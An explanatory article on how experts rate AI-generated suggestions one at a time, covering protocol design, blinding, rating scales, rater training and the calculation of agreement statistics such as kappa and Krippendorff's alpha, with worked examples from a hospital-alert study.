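# Expert ratings of AI-generated suggestions, one at a time: protocols, reliability and limits

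## What a point-wise expert rating is

A point-wise expert rating is a score that someone trained in a field gives to a single proposal, answer or recommendation, using a fixed scale or checklist and without comparing it to another. Researchers and developers collect these ratings to evaluate what large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write about medicine, law, science and other subjects in which many tasks have no answer key. Here, "suggestion" means whatever is being rated, also called a response, output or item, whether a machine or a person wrote it. The method is much older than AI. Examiners have long marked essays one at a time, and much of the theory of rating errors comes from educational testing and psychology.

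An alert in a hospital's electronic record system warns clinicians before they order a live-virus vaccine for a patient with a weakened immune system. A pharmacist who has worked on such alerts for years reads a proposal to add biologic agents for autoimmune disorders, with three named examples, to the list of drugs that trigger it. The pharmacist then rates the statement "This suggestion contains concepts that will be useful for improving the alert" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of this kind from five clinicians. The proposal about biologic agents, which ChatGPT had written, averaged 4.4 for usefulness, although experts on the panel pointed out that one of its three drugs, "etanerfigut", does not exist.

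### Why researchers ask experts, and who counts as one

A computer cannot mark the vaccine proposal against an answer key, as it would a multiple-choice exam, because many different changes might improve the alert and their worth depends on how the hospital works. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of 71 studies, give a similar reason for using human raters. They argue that matching an answer against a predefined one misses whether it suits the situation and is useful in practice. In law, even the outcome of a case is a poor measure of the work's quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who collected practising lawyers' judgements of AI-written legal work in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, observe that a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win because the law favours the client.

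The other reason is that lay readers cannot check the content. Almost anyone outside medicine could mistake the made-up name "Etanerfigut" for a real drug, because it resembles etanercept. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) leaves out crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, partly because they might not label specialised material satisfactorily.

Studies define "expert" differently. In medicine and law, experts usually have at least a licence to practise, plus years of experience. The 51 lawyers in the legal dataset had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Three knee surgeons with more than five years' experience each rated the answers in *Four general-purpose large language models*, while the five specialists in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, on stress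 injuries of bone, had at least 15 years. In fields without licences, studies often look for publications instead. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI can reproduce language-model research, required each expert to meet two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed papers; two recent first-author papers at leading venues; or experience as a reviewer for such venues (or a comparable research record). *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, also sought people who already used language models and knew roughly how developers train them.

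All these requirements concern skill at the work itself. Rating is a separate skill, and employers in educational testing treat it as one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that these employers keep large pools of trained scorers, many with long careers in the job, whereas AI developers often bring in specialists for a temporary project.

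### Four formats

The simplest format is a single overall score. The rater reads the vaccine suggestion and gives it, say, a 4 out of 5 for quality.

With scores on several criteria, the rater gives a separate number for each quality, such as relevance or accuracy. The clinicians in the alert study rated this way, and the suggestion that averaged 4.4 for usefulness averaged 2.2 on a statement about accepting it without edits. A single overall score would have hidden that gap. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and grouped the qualities that researchers had scored into 17 dimensions, including accuracy, empathy and harm. Some researchers average the criteria into one figure, as with the knee surgeons' scores on 13 criteria. That figure can differ from an overall score because a plain average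 gives clarity and harm equal weight, while a surgeon forming an overall judgement might weight them differently.

A checklist is a set of criteria that a suggestion either meets or misses. For each task in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, legal experts wrote a checklist that awards points for particular elements of structure, style and substance and deducts points for invented or irrelevant material. A checklist for the vaccine suggestion might include whether every drug named in the suggestion exists and whether each one suppresses the immune system. The rater still needs pharmacological knowledge to check these criteria, but has less room to decide what matters.

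In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two suggestions for the same task and picks the better one, without scoring either. A useless suggestion can therefore win every comparison if the others are worse.

Single scores, criterion scores and checklists are all point-wise, because the rater answers a question about one suggestion. The isolation is never perfect, since someone who scores several proposals for the same alert in a row will remember the earlier ones. A "rubric" is a written list of criteria or scale descriptions that guides the scoring, but the word can refer to a set of 1-to-5 scales or to a checklist, which makes the formats easy to mix up. Analysts can also turn scores into comparisons afterwards. In one experiment in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a language model rated each answer alone from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score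 counted as the winner. A reader who sees only a win rate therefore can't tell whether the raters scored each answer separately or compared them directly.

### What goes into a score

Suppose three experts each score the same four suggestions once. Statisticians call this a crossed design: every rater scores every suggestion. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score in such a design as a sum of four parts:

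score = general mean + quality of the suggestion + leniency or severity of the rater + remainder

In symbols, x_ij = μ + q_i + r_j + e_ij, for suggestion i and rater j. Here μ is the average over everything, q_i is how far the suggestion stands above or below that average, and r_j is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. Whatever is left over goes into e_ij. An invented example with round numbers:

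| Suggestion | Eva | Noor | Tom | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The general mean is 3. Eva averages one point above it and Tom one point below, so her leniency is +1 and his is −1. Suggestion A also averages one point above the mean. The sum for Eva's score on A is therefore 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is what she gave, so the remainder is zero. On C the sum is 4 for Eva and 2 for Tom, but they gave 5 and 1, so the remainders are +1 and −1.

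Row B is the odd one. Three identical scores look like perfect agreement, yet Eva went a point below her habit and Tom a point above his. They seem to hold different views of B, and their difference in severity happens to cancel it out. (Four suggestions are far too few to pin down anyone's severity, so in a real study all these figures would be rough estimates.)

Rater severity distorts ratings most when different people score different suggestions. If only Tom had scored suggestion A and only Eva had scored suggestion D, both suggestions would have received a 3, even though A's average across all three raters is two points higher than D's.

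The remainder combines several sources of variation. Tom's 1 for suggestion C could mean that he misread it, that he was tired, or that he knows of a danger the others missed. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separates these sources with the example of two judges sentencing the same ten cases. One judge is tougher on average. Either may decide differently on a bad day. Each also has a personal pattern, such as being stricter about some offences or more moved by some defendants, and in many settings this is the largest of the three sources. The score model has a term only for general toughness, so the effects of bad days and personal patterns are both included in the remainder. With one score per rater per suggestion, no calculation can separate them; the same rater has to score the same suggestion again. The distinction matters because an average over raters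 treats Tom's score the same way whether he made a mistake or knew of a real danger.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same suggestion match. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between suggestions, rather than differences between raters or chance. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, which *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* warns against. Raters who give nearly every suggestion a 4 agree almost perfectly, but their scores barely distinguish one suggestion from another. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that reliability also depends on the material, so the same raters will look more reliable when the suggestions vary widely in quality than when they are nearly equal. The health care review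 by Yang and colleagues uses "reliability" in a different sense, to mean whether people can trust an AI's answers.

A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. In cardiology, experts once widely agreed on a treatment and were wrong. Certain extra heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of sudden death, and doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them without verified evidence that this saved lives, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. Doctors used the drugs widely through the 1980s, although some researchers had published doubts as early as 1983, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Then a trial assigned 1,498 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators stopped it early, after an average of ten months, because the risk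 of death on the drugs was 2.5 times that on the placebo.

If someone had asked a panel of cardiologists in 1985 to rate "suppress the extra beats" from 1 to 5, the scores would probably have been high and close together, so agreement would have been good. Reliability could have been good too, if the panel had also rated some plainly worse ideas. But the scores would have been worthless as a measure of whether the treatment kept patients alive. Sibony and Sunstein compare this kind of error to five shooters whose shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. Without an answer key, we can see how close the ratings are to each other but not how far they are from the right answer.

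The score model cannot separate an error shared by the whole profession from quality, because it defines "quality" as the average rating a suggestion would get from all possible raters of the same kind, and that average includes the error. Shared errors can also arise without a false medical theory. In their legal study, Yang and colleagues note that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface cues that are only loosely connected to quality.

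Reliability still matters because, as ten Hove and colleagues note, it limits how valid the scores can be. If most of the variation in scores comes from who rated and on what day, the scores cannot closely track anything else.

### Three claims a study may make

The claim "This suggestion is good" compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the hospital adopts anything with a 4 or higher. It would adopt A and C on Eva's scores, only A on Noor's, and nothing on Tom's. Ten Hove and colleagues call this an absolute inference and give school exams and diagnostic tests as examples. A rater's severity fully affects the result, so anyone making the claim needs some reason to think that a 4 from these raters means what the reader supposes.

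To judge whether one suggestion is better than another, we need only the difference between their scores. Tom's severity doesn't affect that difference if the same people scored both suggestions. He, Eva and Noor all put A exactly two points above D. But raters' opinions about particular suggestions still affect the comparison. B and C tie on average, although Eva puts C two points ahead and Tom puts B two points ahead. With a different colleague in Noor's place, the tie could easily have broken either way.

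A claim that one system is better than another compares their averages over many suggestions, including ones neither system has written yet. If one chatbot produced A and B and another produced C and D, their averages would be 3.5 and 2.5. But two suggestions are a very small sample of what a chatbot can produce, and adding raters would not fix that. It also matters here which raters score which suggestions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings simply because one rater is harsher.

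A claim about a system as a whole also does not necessarily apply to each of its suggestions. In the hospital-alert study, the clinicians rated human-written suggestions 3.5 for usefulness on average and ChatGPT's 2.7, yet ChatGPT wrote 9 of the 20 highest-scoring suggestions.

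## How a rating protocol is built

Before experts rate anything, a research team has to decide which suggestions to use, what to hide about them, which questions to ask and how to word the scale. The hospital-alert study by Liu and colleagues illustrates most of these decisions. It is outdated as a test of AI because the suggestions came from an early ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5, but its protocol is less dated, and the article describes each step in enough detail for a reader to test it.

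### Seven alerts and 65 suggestions

The researchers took seven alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Four physicians and a pharmacist had already reviewed these alerts in an earlier clean-up programme and made 29 suggestions. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the logic of each alert, asked which exclusions or drugs were missing, and collected another 36 suggestions.

The researchers grouped the 65 suggestions by alert and mixed the human and AI ones in random order within each group. Human suggestions often contained record numbers that ChatGPT could not have had access to, so the researchers replaced these with plain descriptions, such as "immunosuppressant medications" for "grouper [1234]". The five raters, all trained in designing such alerts, came from internal medicine, anaesthesiology, pharmacy, emergency medicine and paediatrics. They knew the list held both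 human and AI suggestions, but not which was which. For each alert, they had a description, the full logic and a link to further details. They rated their agreement with eight statements about each suggestion on a five-point scale, and could add a comment.

| Statement (shortened) | ChatGPT | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I understand this suggestion | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| It includes relevant concepts | 3.6 | 3.8 |
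| It will be useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| I can accept it without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| I will recommend a workflow change outside this alert | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| It is redundant with the existing logic | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| It is inverted (an exclusion that should be an inclusion, say) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| It may contribute to bias | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Overall average, with the last three reversed | 3.3 | 3.6 |

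The differences in usefulness, acceptance and the overall average were statistically significant; the others were not.

None of the eight statements is about whether the suggestion is true. This helps explain why the proposal with the made-up drug "etanerfigut" averaged 4.4 for usefulness. Adding biologic agents to the list is a good idea, even if the third drug named doesn't exist. The proposal's low acceptance score of 2.2 didn't reveal the problem either, because several suggestions for the same alert with no invented drug scored between 2.2 and 2.6. Only the comments exposed the error. In a more recent protocol, *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three blood-cancer specialists marked whether fabricated information was present as a separate yes or no. Such an item is easy to add, but it only works if raters check the names as well as the gist.

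### Did the blinding hold?

Researchers hide the source of a suggestion because an expert's distrust or admiration of AI may affect the score. But the source may still be clear from the writing. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 134 characters and the human ones 58. ChatGPT tended to write whole sentences with examples, while one human suggestion reads, in full, "Pregnant patients." The researchers acknowledge that the length and tone may have revealed which suggestions were AI-written, but they don't report testing how often the raters could tell.

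The simplest check on blinding is to ask the raters to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each answer. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, did this with 50 questions about radiotherapy, each answered by three specialists and one language model. The physicians who had submitted the questions correctly identified 78% of the human answers and 72% of the AI answers. Since three answers in four were human, a rater who was only guessing might have said "human" three times in four and been right about 75% of the human answers but only 25% of the AI ones. Pure guessing gives two rates that add up to about 100%, whatever the mix of human and AI answers. Here they add up to 150%, so the blinding had largely failed. The AI answers were about twice as long as the experts' (a median of 35.5 words against 16.7), even though the researchers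 had told the model to be very brief.

It is hard to say how a failed blind affects the scores. If the clinicians in the alert study recognised ChatGPT and distrusted it, the 0.8-point gap in usefulness is too large. But raters may also mistake length for substance. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' questions. The answers written by doctors were the shortest. When the physicians rated whole answers, the doctors' averaged 0.78 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.92 and 0.93 for two language models. When they rated single sentences, the doctors' answers averaged 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that length and style influenced the ratings of whole answers. If the same thing happened with the alerts, ChatGPT's suggestions were rated too highly, and the true gap is wider than 0.8 points.

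*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded with unblinded ratings. Five physicians put their own clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and scored the answers. Later they scored answers to new dilemmas without knowing whether an AI or a human researcher had written them. The median score for AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both rounds. This is mildly reassuring, but the blinded round also used different dilemmas, and researchers operated the AI systems instead of the physicians. The unblinded round included no human answers, so the study cannot show whether knowing the source biases a comparison between AI and human answers.

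For the blinded round, Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave all answers a similar layout, length and style. This protects the blind better than removing names and formatting, but it changes what the experts are rating. Users of a long-winded chatbot would still have to read its full answers. In the alert study, ChatGPT's suggestions were left unchanged and only human ones were reworded. Some had a record number removed, a detail that might have let a colleague accept the suggestion without edits.

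### What the average of eight statements means

Liu and colleagues calculated the overall score by reversing the ratings for redundancy, inversion and bias, so that a high number was always good, and then averaging all eight ratings. They reasoned that a score built from several items is more stable than a single rating. That is true when the items all measure the same thing, but these eight do not.

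Take an invented suggestion that is clear, harmless and worthless. A rater gives it 5 for understanding and 1 each for relevance, usefulness, acceptance and workflow change. It isn't redundant, inverted or biased, so it gets 1 on each of those statements, which becomes 5 after reversal:

(5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 8 = 24 / 8 = 3

A score of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, which affects how to read the results. The article reports that 27 of ChatGPT's 36 suggestions (75%) had an overall score of 3 or higher, but only 15 reached 3 for usefulness and only 2 for acceptance without edits.

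A perfect suggestion may also average less than 5. The workflow statement is about changes outside the alert, and a perfect suggestion that needs none would get 1 on that statement and 5 on the rest, for an average of 4.5. The average hides differences between statements too. Human suggestions led by 0.8 for usefulness and 1.0 for acceptance, but by only 0.3 overall, because the two groups scored much the same on the other six statements.

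To reach a single verdict, it is better to choose one criterion as the main outcome or to count only the suggestions that pass every criterion. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* used accuracy as its main outcome and reported the other criteria alongside it. Under the second method, a clear but useless suggestion does not count.

### Noninferior by how much?

One stated aim of the alert study was to assess whether ChatGPT's suggestions were noninferior to human ones, meaning not worse by more than an acceptable amount. In such a test, researchers set this amount, called the margin, before seeing the data. They then calculate a confidence interval for the actual shortfall and check whether the whole interval lies below the margin.

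Liu and colleagues reported no noninferiority margin; they used an ordinary test for a difference and found one. With a margin of half a point, ChatGPT would have failed on usefulness and acceptance, where its average fell short by 0.8 and 1.0, but it might have passed on the overall score, where it fell short by 0.3. The result therefore depends on the margin and on which score counts, and a team that chooses both after seeing the data can nearly always find a combination that passes. The lack of a significant difference in understanding or relevance doesn't establish noninferiority either, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

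The article concludes only that ChatGPT can add ideas to those of human reviewers, which doesn't require noninferiority. Nine of the 20 top-scoring suggestions came from ChatGPT, which is fair evidence that experts liked some of its ideas.

### Rating scientific reviews point by point

A larger and more recent protocol avoids the average. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose peer reviews are public, and had three AI models from late 2025 review the same manuscripts. They split each human review by hand into single points of criticism and told the models to write theirs as separate points. Forty-five scientists in matching fields rated 2,960 of these points over 469 hours.

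Each scientist judged a point in a fixed order:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt meant "not correct", and the rating stopped there.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for instance) or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, is there enough evidence for it?

One scientist rated each point for 55 of the papers, and two scientists rated each point for the other 27, which supplied 908 points. More than two thirds of the points therefore have only one scientist's rating.

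The fixed order saves work because raters don't have to judge the importance of a false criticism. But the first question covers both truth and clarity, so an important but badly worded criticism counts as "not correct". The etanerfigut suggestion would probably have failed at the first question, and no score would have shown that its main idea was good.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct points (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
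| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

(The top- and lowest-rated humans are those whom the scientists picked for each paper. To pass all three, a point had to reach the highest level of significance.)

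All three models were correct less often than the best human reviewer, but the points they got right were more significant. The lower correctness is probably real, although unclear wording may account for some of it. The result on significance is less certain, because the researchers told the models to raise at most five points and only significant ones, while the human reviewers averaged 8.8 points and could mention typos. If a human reviewer makes two significant points, scored 2 each, and six marginal ones, scored 1 each, the mean significance is (2 × 2 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 1.25. Without the marginal points, the same reviewer would score 2, the maximum. Averaging by paper stops long reviews from outweighing short ones, but minor points still lower a human reviewer's average. Kim and colleagues nevertheless say that it removes the imbalance, and they describe the limit of five as a stricter standard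 for the AI.

The ratings were not blinded, because the rating sheets labelled the AI reviews as such. The layout would have identified them even without the labels, since every AI point came with a set of quotations as evidence. The researchers had required these quotations, which may also have helped the models on the third question.

### A whole answer or its parts

Splitting reviews into points was also a choice, and Bologna and colleagues tested a similar one by having physicians rate some answers whole and others one sentence at a time. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random scoring, agreement about correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences. Agreement about relevance was 0.71 for whole answers but about 0.3 for sentences. This makes sense because a rater can check a fact on its own but needs the surrounding sentences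 to judge relevance. The physicians agreed poorly with either method on whether an answer warned of risks, which required them to notice what was missing.

The gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks, because nearly every sentence was correct, which by itself raises agreement. Rating by sentence also took longer, 460 seconds per answer compared with 239, although rating three sentences per answer gave much the same results as rating six, with about half the effort. The choice between rating by sentence and rating the whole text hardly matters for short proposals like those about the hospital alerts.

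### How many points, and what they mean

Five-point scales are customary, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and language-model ratings of the same material on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with otherwise identical instructions. The human and model scores agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale. This is useful for replacing human raters with an automatic grader, but it does not show that scores from 0 to 5 are more accurate.

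In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared a five-point scale with a scale offering "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Two of the five people who used the shorter scale complained that it was too coarse and wanted an option like "partly true". The five-point group mostly liked their scale and took 26 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the other group. Each method had only five raters, none of them chosen for expertise, so these results are weak evidence at most.

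Bologna and colleagues collected ratings on a five-point scale and then merged them into three categories, because they thought the distinction between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but no information. Merging categories raises agreement almost automatically, so the improvement does not prove that the finer distinctions were uninformative. One practical reason to collect ratings on five points anyway is that an analyst can merge categories later but cannot split them.

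The meaning of a scale's points probably matters more than their number. On an agree–disagree scale, the number measures how strongly a rater endorses a statement, but readers can easily mistake it for the amount of a quality such as usefulness. Liu and colleagues describe ChatGPT's average of 2.7 for usefulness as "neither agree nor disagree" in one place and as moderate usefulness in another, which are different findings. A rater who picks the middle option may find the suggestion moderately useful, be undecided, or not know.

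Researchers can avoid this by describing each point in words. In the oncology study, 4 meant completely accurate, 3 mostly accurate, 2 partially accurate and 1 inaccurate, which also removed the neutral middle. The scientists in the peer-review study had a written definition for each level of significance, but pairs of them chose the same level only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness. The difference is partly because significance had three levels and correctness had two. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, also found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for some specialists. It recommends showing raters examples of each level and letting them discuss the differences.

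### Practice sessions

This is roughly what trainers in medical education call frame-of-reference training. As *Teaching raters to see* describes it, raters study examples of different quality, score some for practice, get feedback and talk through their reasons.

The best evidence for training raters comes from research funding. *Grant Peer Review* reports that a short course on the US National Institutes of Health rating scale made reviewers' scores more reliable. The course helped experienced reviewers as well as novices, and the experienced ones may have overestimated how well they knew the scale.

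Trials among surgeons have been less encouraging. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review of the research, describes a trial in which eight surgeons scored a video of someone tying a knot. A training video about rating errors made no difference, but the untrained group was already consistent, with a reliability of 0.80, so there was little room to improve. In another trial, 44 surgeons took either a long or a short version of frame-of-reference training. Scores matched an expert consensus 88% of the time after the long version and 80% after the short one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both trials were small. Perhaps practice helps most when a scale can be read in several ways, unlike a checklist for a simple knot.

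Teams mostly follow custom in deciding how much practice raters need. In *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' reflective writing, five teachers scored 22 practice texts over three meetings and stopped once their reliability reached 0.80. This rule is reasonable, but it can overstate reliability, because an estimate from so few texts is imprecise and may reach the target by chance. It is safer to calculate reliability again on the real ratings.

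Some AI studies give raters no practice. Kim and colleagues held no training session but invited the scientists to send questions. Bologna and colleagues, by contrast, ran two pilot rounds in which physicians who disagreed widely had to explain their ratings. Raters could also consult a codebook of definitions and examples throughout.

### Order effects

An expert who has just read three excellent suggestions may find the fourth disappointing, which psychologists call a contrast effect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, on practical exams for medical students, reports that examiners give borderline candidates lower scores after seeing good ones, without noticing it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found evidence of the opposite among essay markers, an assimilation effect in which a good essay raises the score of the next one.

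Since the bias can run either way, no simple correction will remove it afterwards. The usual remedy is to randomize the order of the suggestions, which works best when each rater gets a different order. If all five clinicians in the alert study saw the same random order, the bias lowered (or raised) all five ratings of whichever suggestion followed the best one.

Random order is also less effective when similar suggestions stay together. Grouping suggestions by alert spared the clinicians from rereading each alert's logic, but it encouraged them to compare suggestions. For the vaccine alert, they scored a human proposal to make the list of immunosuppressant drugs "more complete" alongside ChatGPT proposals that named particular drugs. The human proposal may well have looked vaguer beside them than it would have alone.

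A team can measure these effects by showing the same item at different points. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) used an exam in which recorded performances appeared among the live candidates, early for some examiners and late for others. Bologna and colleagues applied the same idea by having each physician rate six answers again at the end of the study, but the scale was too small to be conclusive.

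### "Outside my expertise", and reasons in words

The clinicians who rated the hospital alerts came from five specialties, and each of them rated suggestions about vaccines, eye drops, childhood bronchiolitis and blood thinners. The article mentions no option for "I can't judge this". Two of ChatGPT's top suggestions have average usefulness scores of 4.5 and 4.3, which five whole-number scores cannot produce (the nearest possible averages are 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6). At least one clinician must therefore have left the usefulness statement blank for each, but readers cannot tell whether this was from doubt or oversight. Others may have chosen 3 when they didn't know, which then counted as a middling rating.

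Other teams deal with gaps in raters' expertise in different ways. Kim and colleagues sent each scientist a list of ten papers and asked which ones they felt qualified to judge. Bologna and colleagues asked physicians how confident they felt about each rating, and their confidence averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for both sentences and whole answers. None of these studies compared ratings with and without an opt-out, so the case for offering one rests on common sense. The drawback of an opt-out is that when raters skip different suggestions, each suggestion gets a different panel, and a suggestion can look better because a harsh rater skipped it.

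The evidence for asking experts to explain their scores is better. The comments in the alert study exposed the invented drug, and also showed that one expert thought a suggestion about chemotherapy and radiation should cover only chemotherapy. When rating a suggestion about nausea after surgery, two clinicians found it useful to flag antidepressants as a risk, but a third objected that some studies had found these drugs might reduce nausea. Averaging their scores would have produced a middling result and hidden this factual dispute.

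The raters in the study by Popp and colleagues often left the comment box empty until a supervisor reminded them, and they said more in interviews afterwards. The scientists in the peer-review study wrote 767 comments on individual points, about one for every five ratings. Some were very specific, such as one that cited the line numbers where a paper described a correction that an AI-generated review had listed as missing. A reasonable compromise would be to require a reason only for very low scores or where two raters' scores are far apart, but that is a guess about what busy experts will accept.

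### Which suggestions to rate

Ratings only describe the suggestions that someone chose to collect. Liu and colleagues chose alerts for which human suggestions already existed, and rated every suggestion they had. But the vaccine alert alone accounts for 10 of the 20 top-scoring suggestions, including six of the nine from ChatGPT. Usefulness scores differed significantly between alerts. With only seven alerts, one that happens to suit the chatbot can strongly affect the overall result.

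A random sample of real tasks is less vulnerable to this problem. Physicians in ten European radiotherapy departments wrote down 133 questions that came up in their daily work, and Dennstädt and colleagues discarded seven and drew 50 of the rest at random. The peer-review study could not sample as freely because it needed papers with public reviews and a public early draft, so all 82 of its papers had eventually been published in a journal. It is still unknown how well the AI reviewers would do on the weak manuscripts that journals reject.

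A language model can also give a different answer each time, so someone has to choose which answer the experts see. Popp and colleagues generated 20 texts with each of four models and kept the best and worst from each. Other models' best texts beat GPT-4's best, but GPT-4 came first on average because its worst text was much better than theirs. Rating only the extremes shows a model's range but shows little about its typical text, and the wide spread in quality inflates reliability.

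Sampling outputs from live use can miss some kinds of error. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of an AI system that checks clinicians' notes, an expert panel rated 1,000 AI outputs linked to red alerts, the warnings given when the system classifies something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The panel judged 92% of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Because every output in the sample came with a warning, that figure doesn't measure how often the system failed to warn when it should have.

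## How agreement and reliability are calculated

Several statistics measure how well raters agree, and they can give very different results for the same scores. The invented ratings by Eva, Noor and Tom are enough to show how each one works:

| Suggestion | Eva | Noor | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave a suggestion the same score. Three raters make three pairs per suggestion, so the four suggestions yield 12 pairs. Only the three pairs for B match, which gives 3/12, or 25%. Many studies also count scores one point apart as agreement. That adds two pairs for A and two for D, and the figure rises to 7/12, or 58%.

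These percentages are easy to understand, but they include agreement by chance. Suppose two raters don't read the suggestions and each toss a coin to choose between 3 and 4 for every one. They will give the same score about half the time and will always be within one point of each other.

### Kappa, AC1 and alpha

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for luck when two raters sort items into categories:

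κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. The result is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose again that the hospital adopts any suggestion with a 4 or higher, so those scores count as a yes. Eva says yes to A and C, and Noor only to A, so they agree on three of the four suggestions and p_a is 0.75. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is calculated from how often each rater says yes. Eva says yes half the time and Noor a quarter of the time, so by chance both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 of cases and no in 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. That makes p_e 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

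On the original five-point scores, kappa is 0 for every pair of raters. Eva and Noor match only on B, or 25% of the suggestions, and they would match on 25% by chance because each gives a 3 half the time. Plain kappa treats a 5 and a 4 as just as much of a mismatch as a 5 and a 1, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between scores, Eva and Noor's kappa rises to 0.40. A kappa from a five-point scale therefore means little unless the researchers say whether they weighted it.

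The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks that kappa overestimates luck when one category is very common. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same formula as kappa but a different p_e. The reasoning is that raters agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and a guess between two categories will match half the time. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the raters use the categories, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. This is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all answers are the same. Multiplying by one half gives

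p_e = 2p(1 − p)

For Eva and Noor, p is 0.375, p_e is 0.47 and AC1 is 0.53. AC1 is close to their kappa of 0.5 because their yes and no answers are fairly balanced.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of matches:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same suggestion, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole table. For numerical scores, the disagreement is the squared difference. Suggestion A's three pairs of scores have squared differences of 1, 1 and 4; B's are all 0; C's are 4, 4 and 16; and D's are 1, 1 and 4. These total 36 over 12 pairs, so D_o is 3. D_e, the average across all 66 pairs of the twelve scores, is 3.27. Alpha is 1 − 3/3.27 = 0.08, so two scores for the same suggestion are barely closer together than two scores picked at random.

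*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095. They used one category for 14 of their 20 answers, so they would be expected to agree on about 56% of the items by chance.

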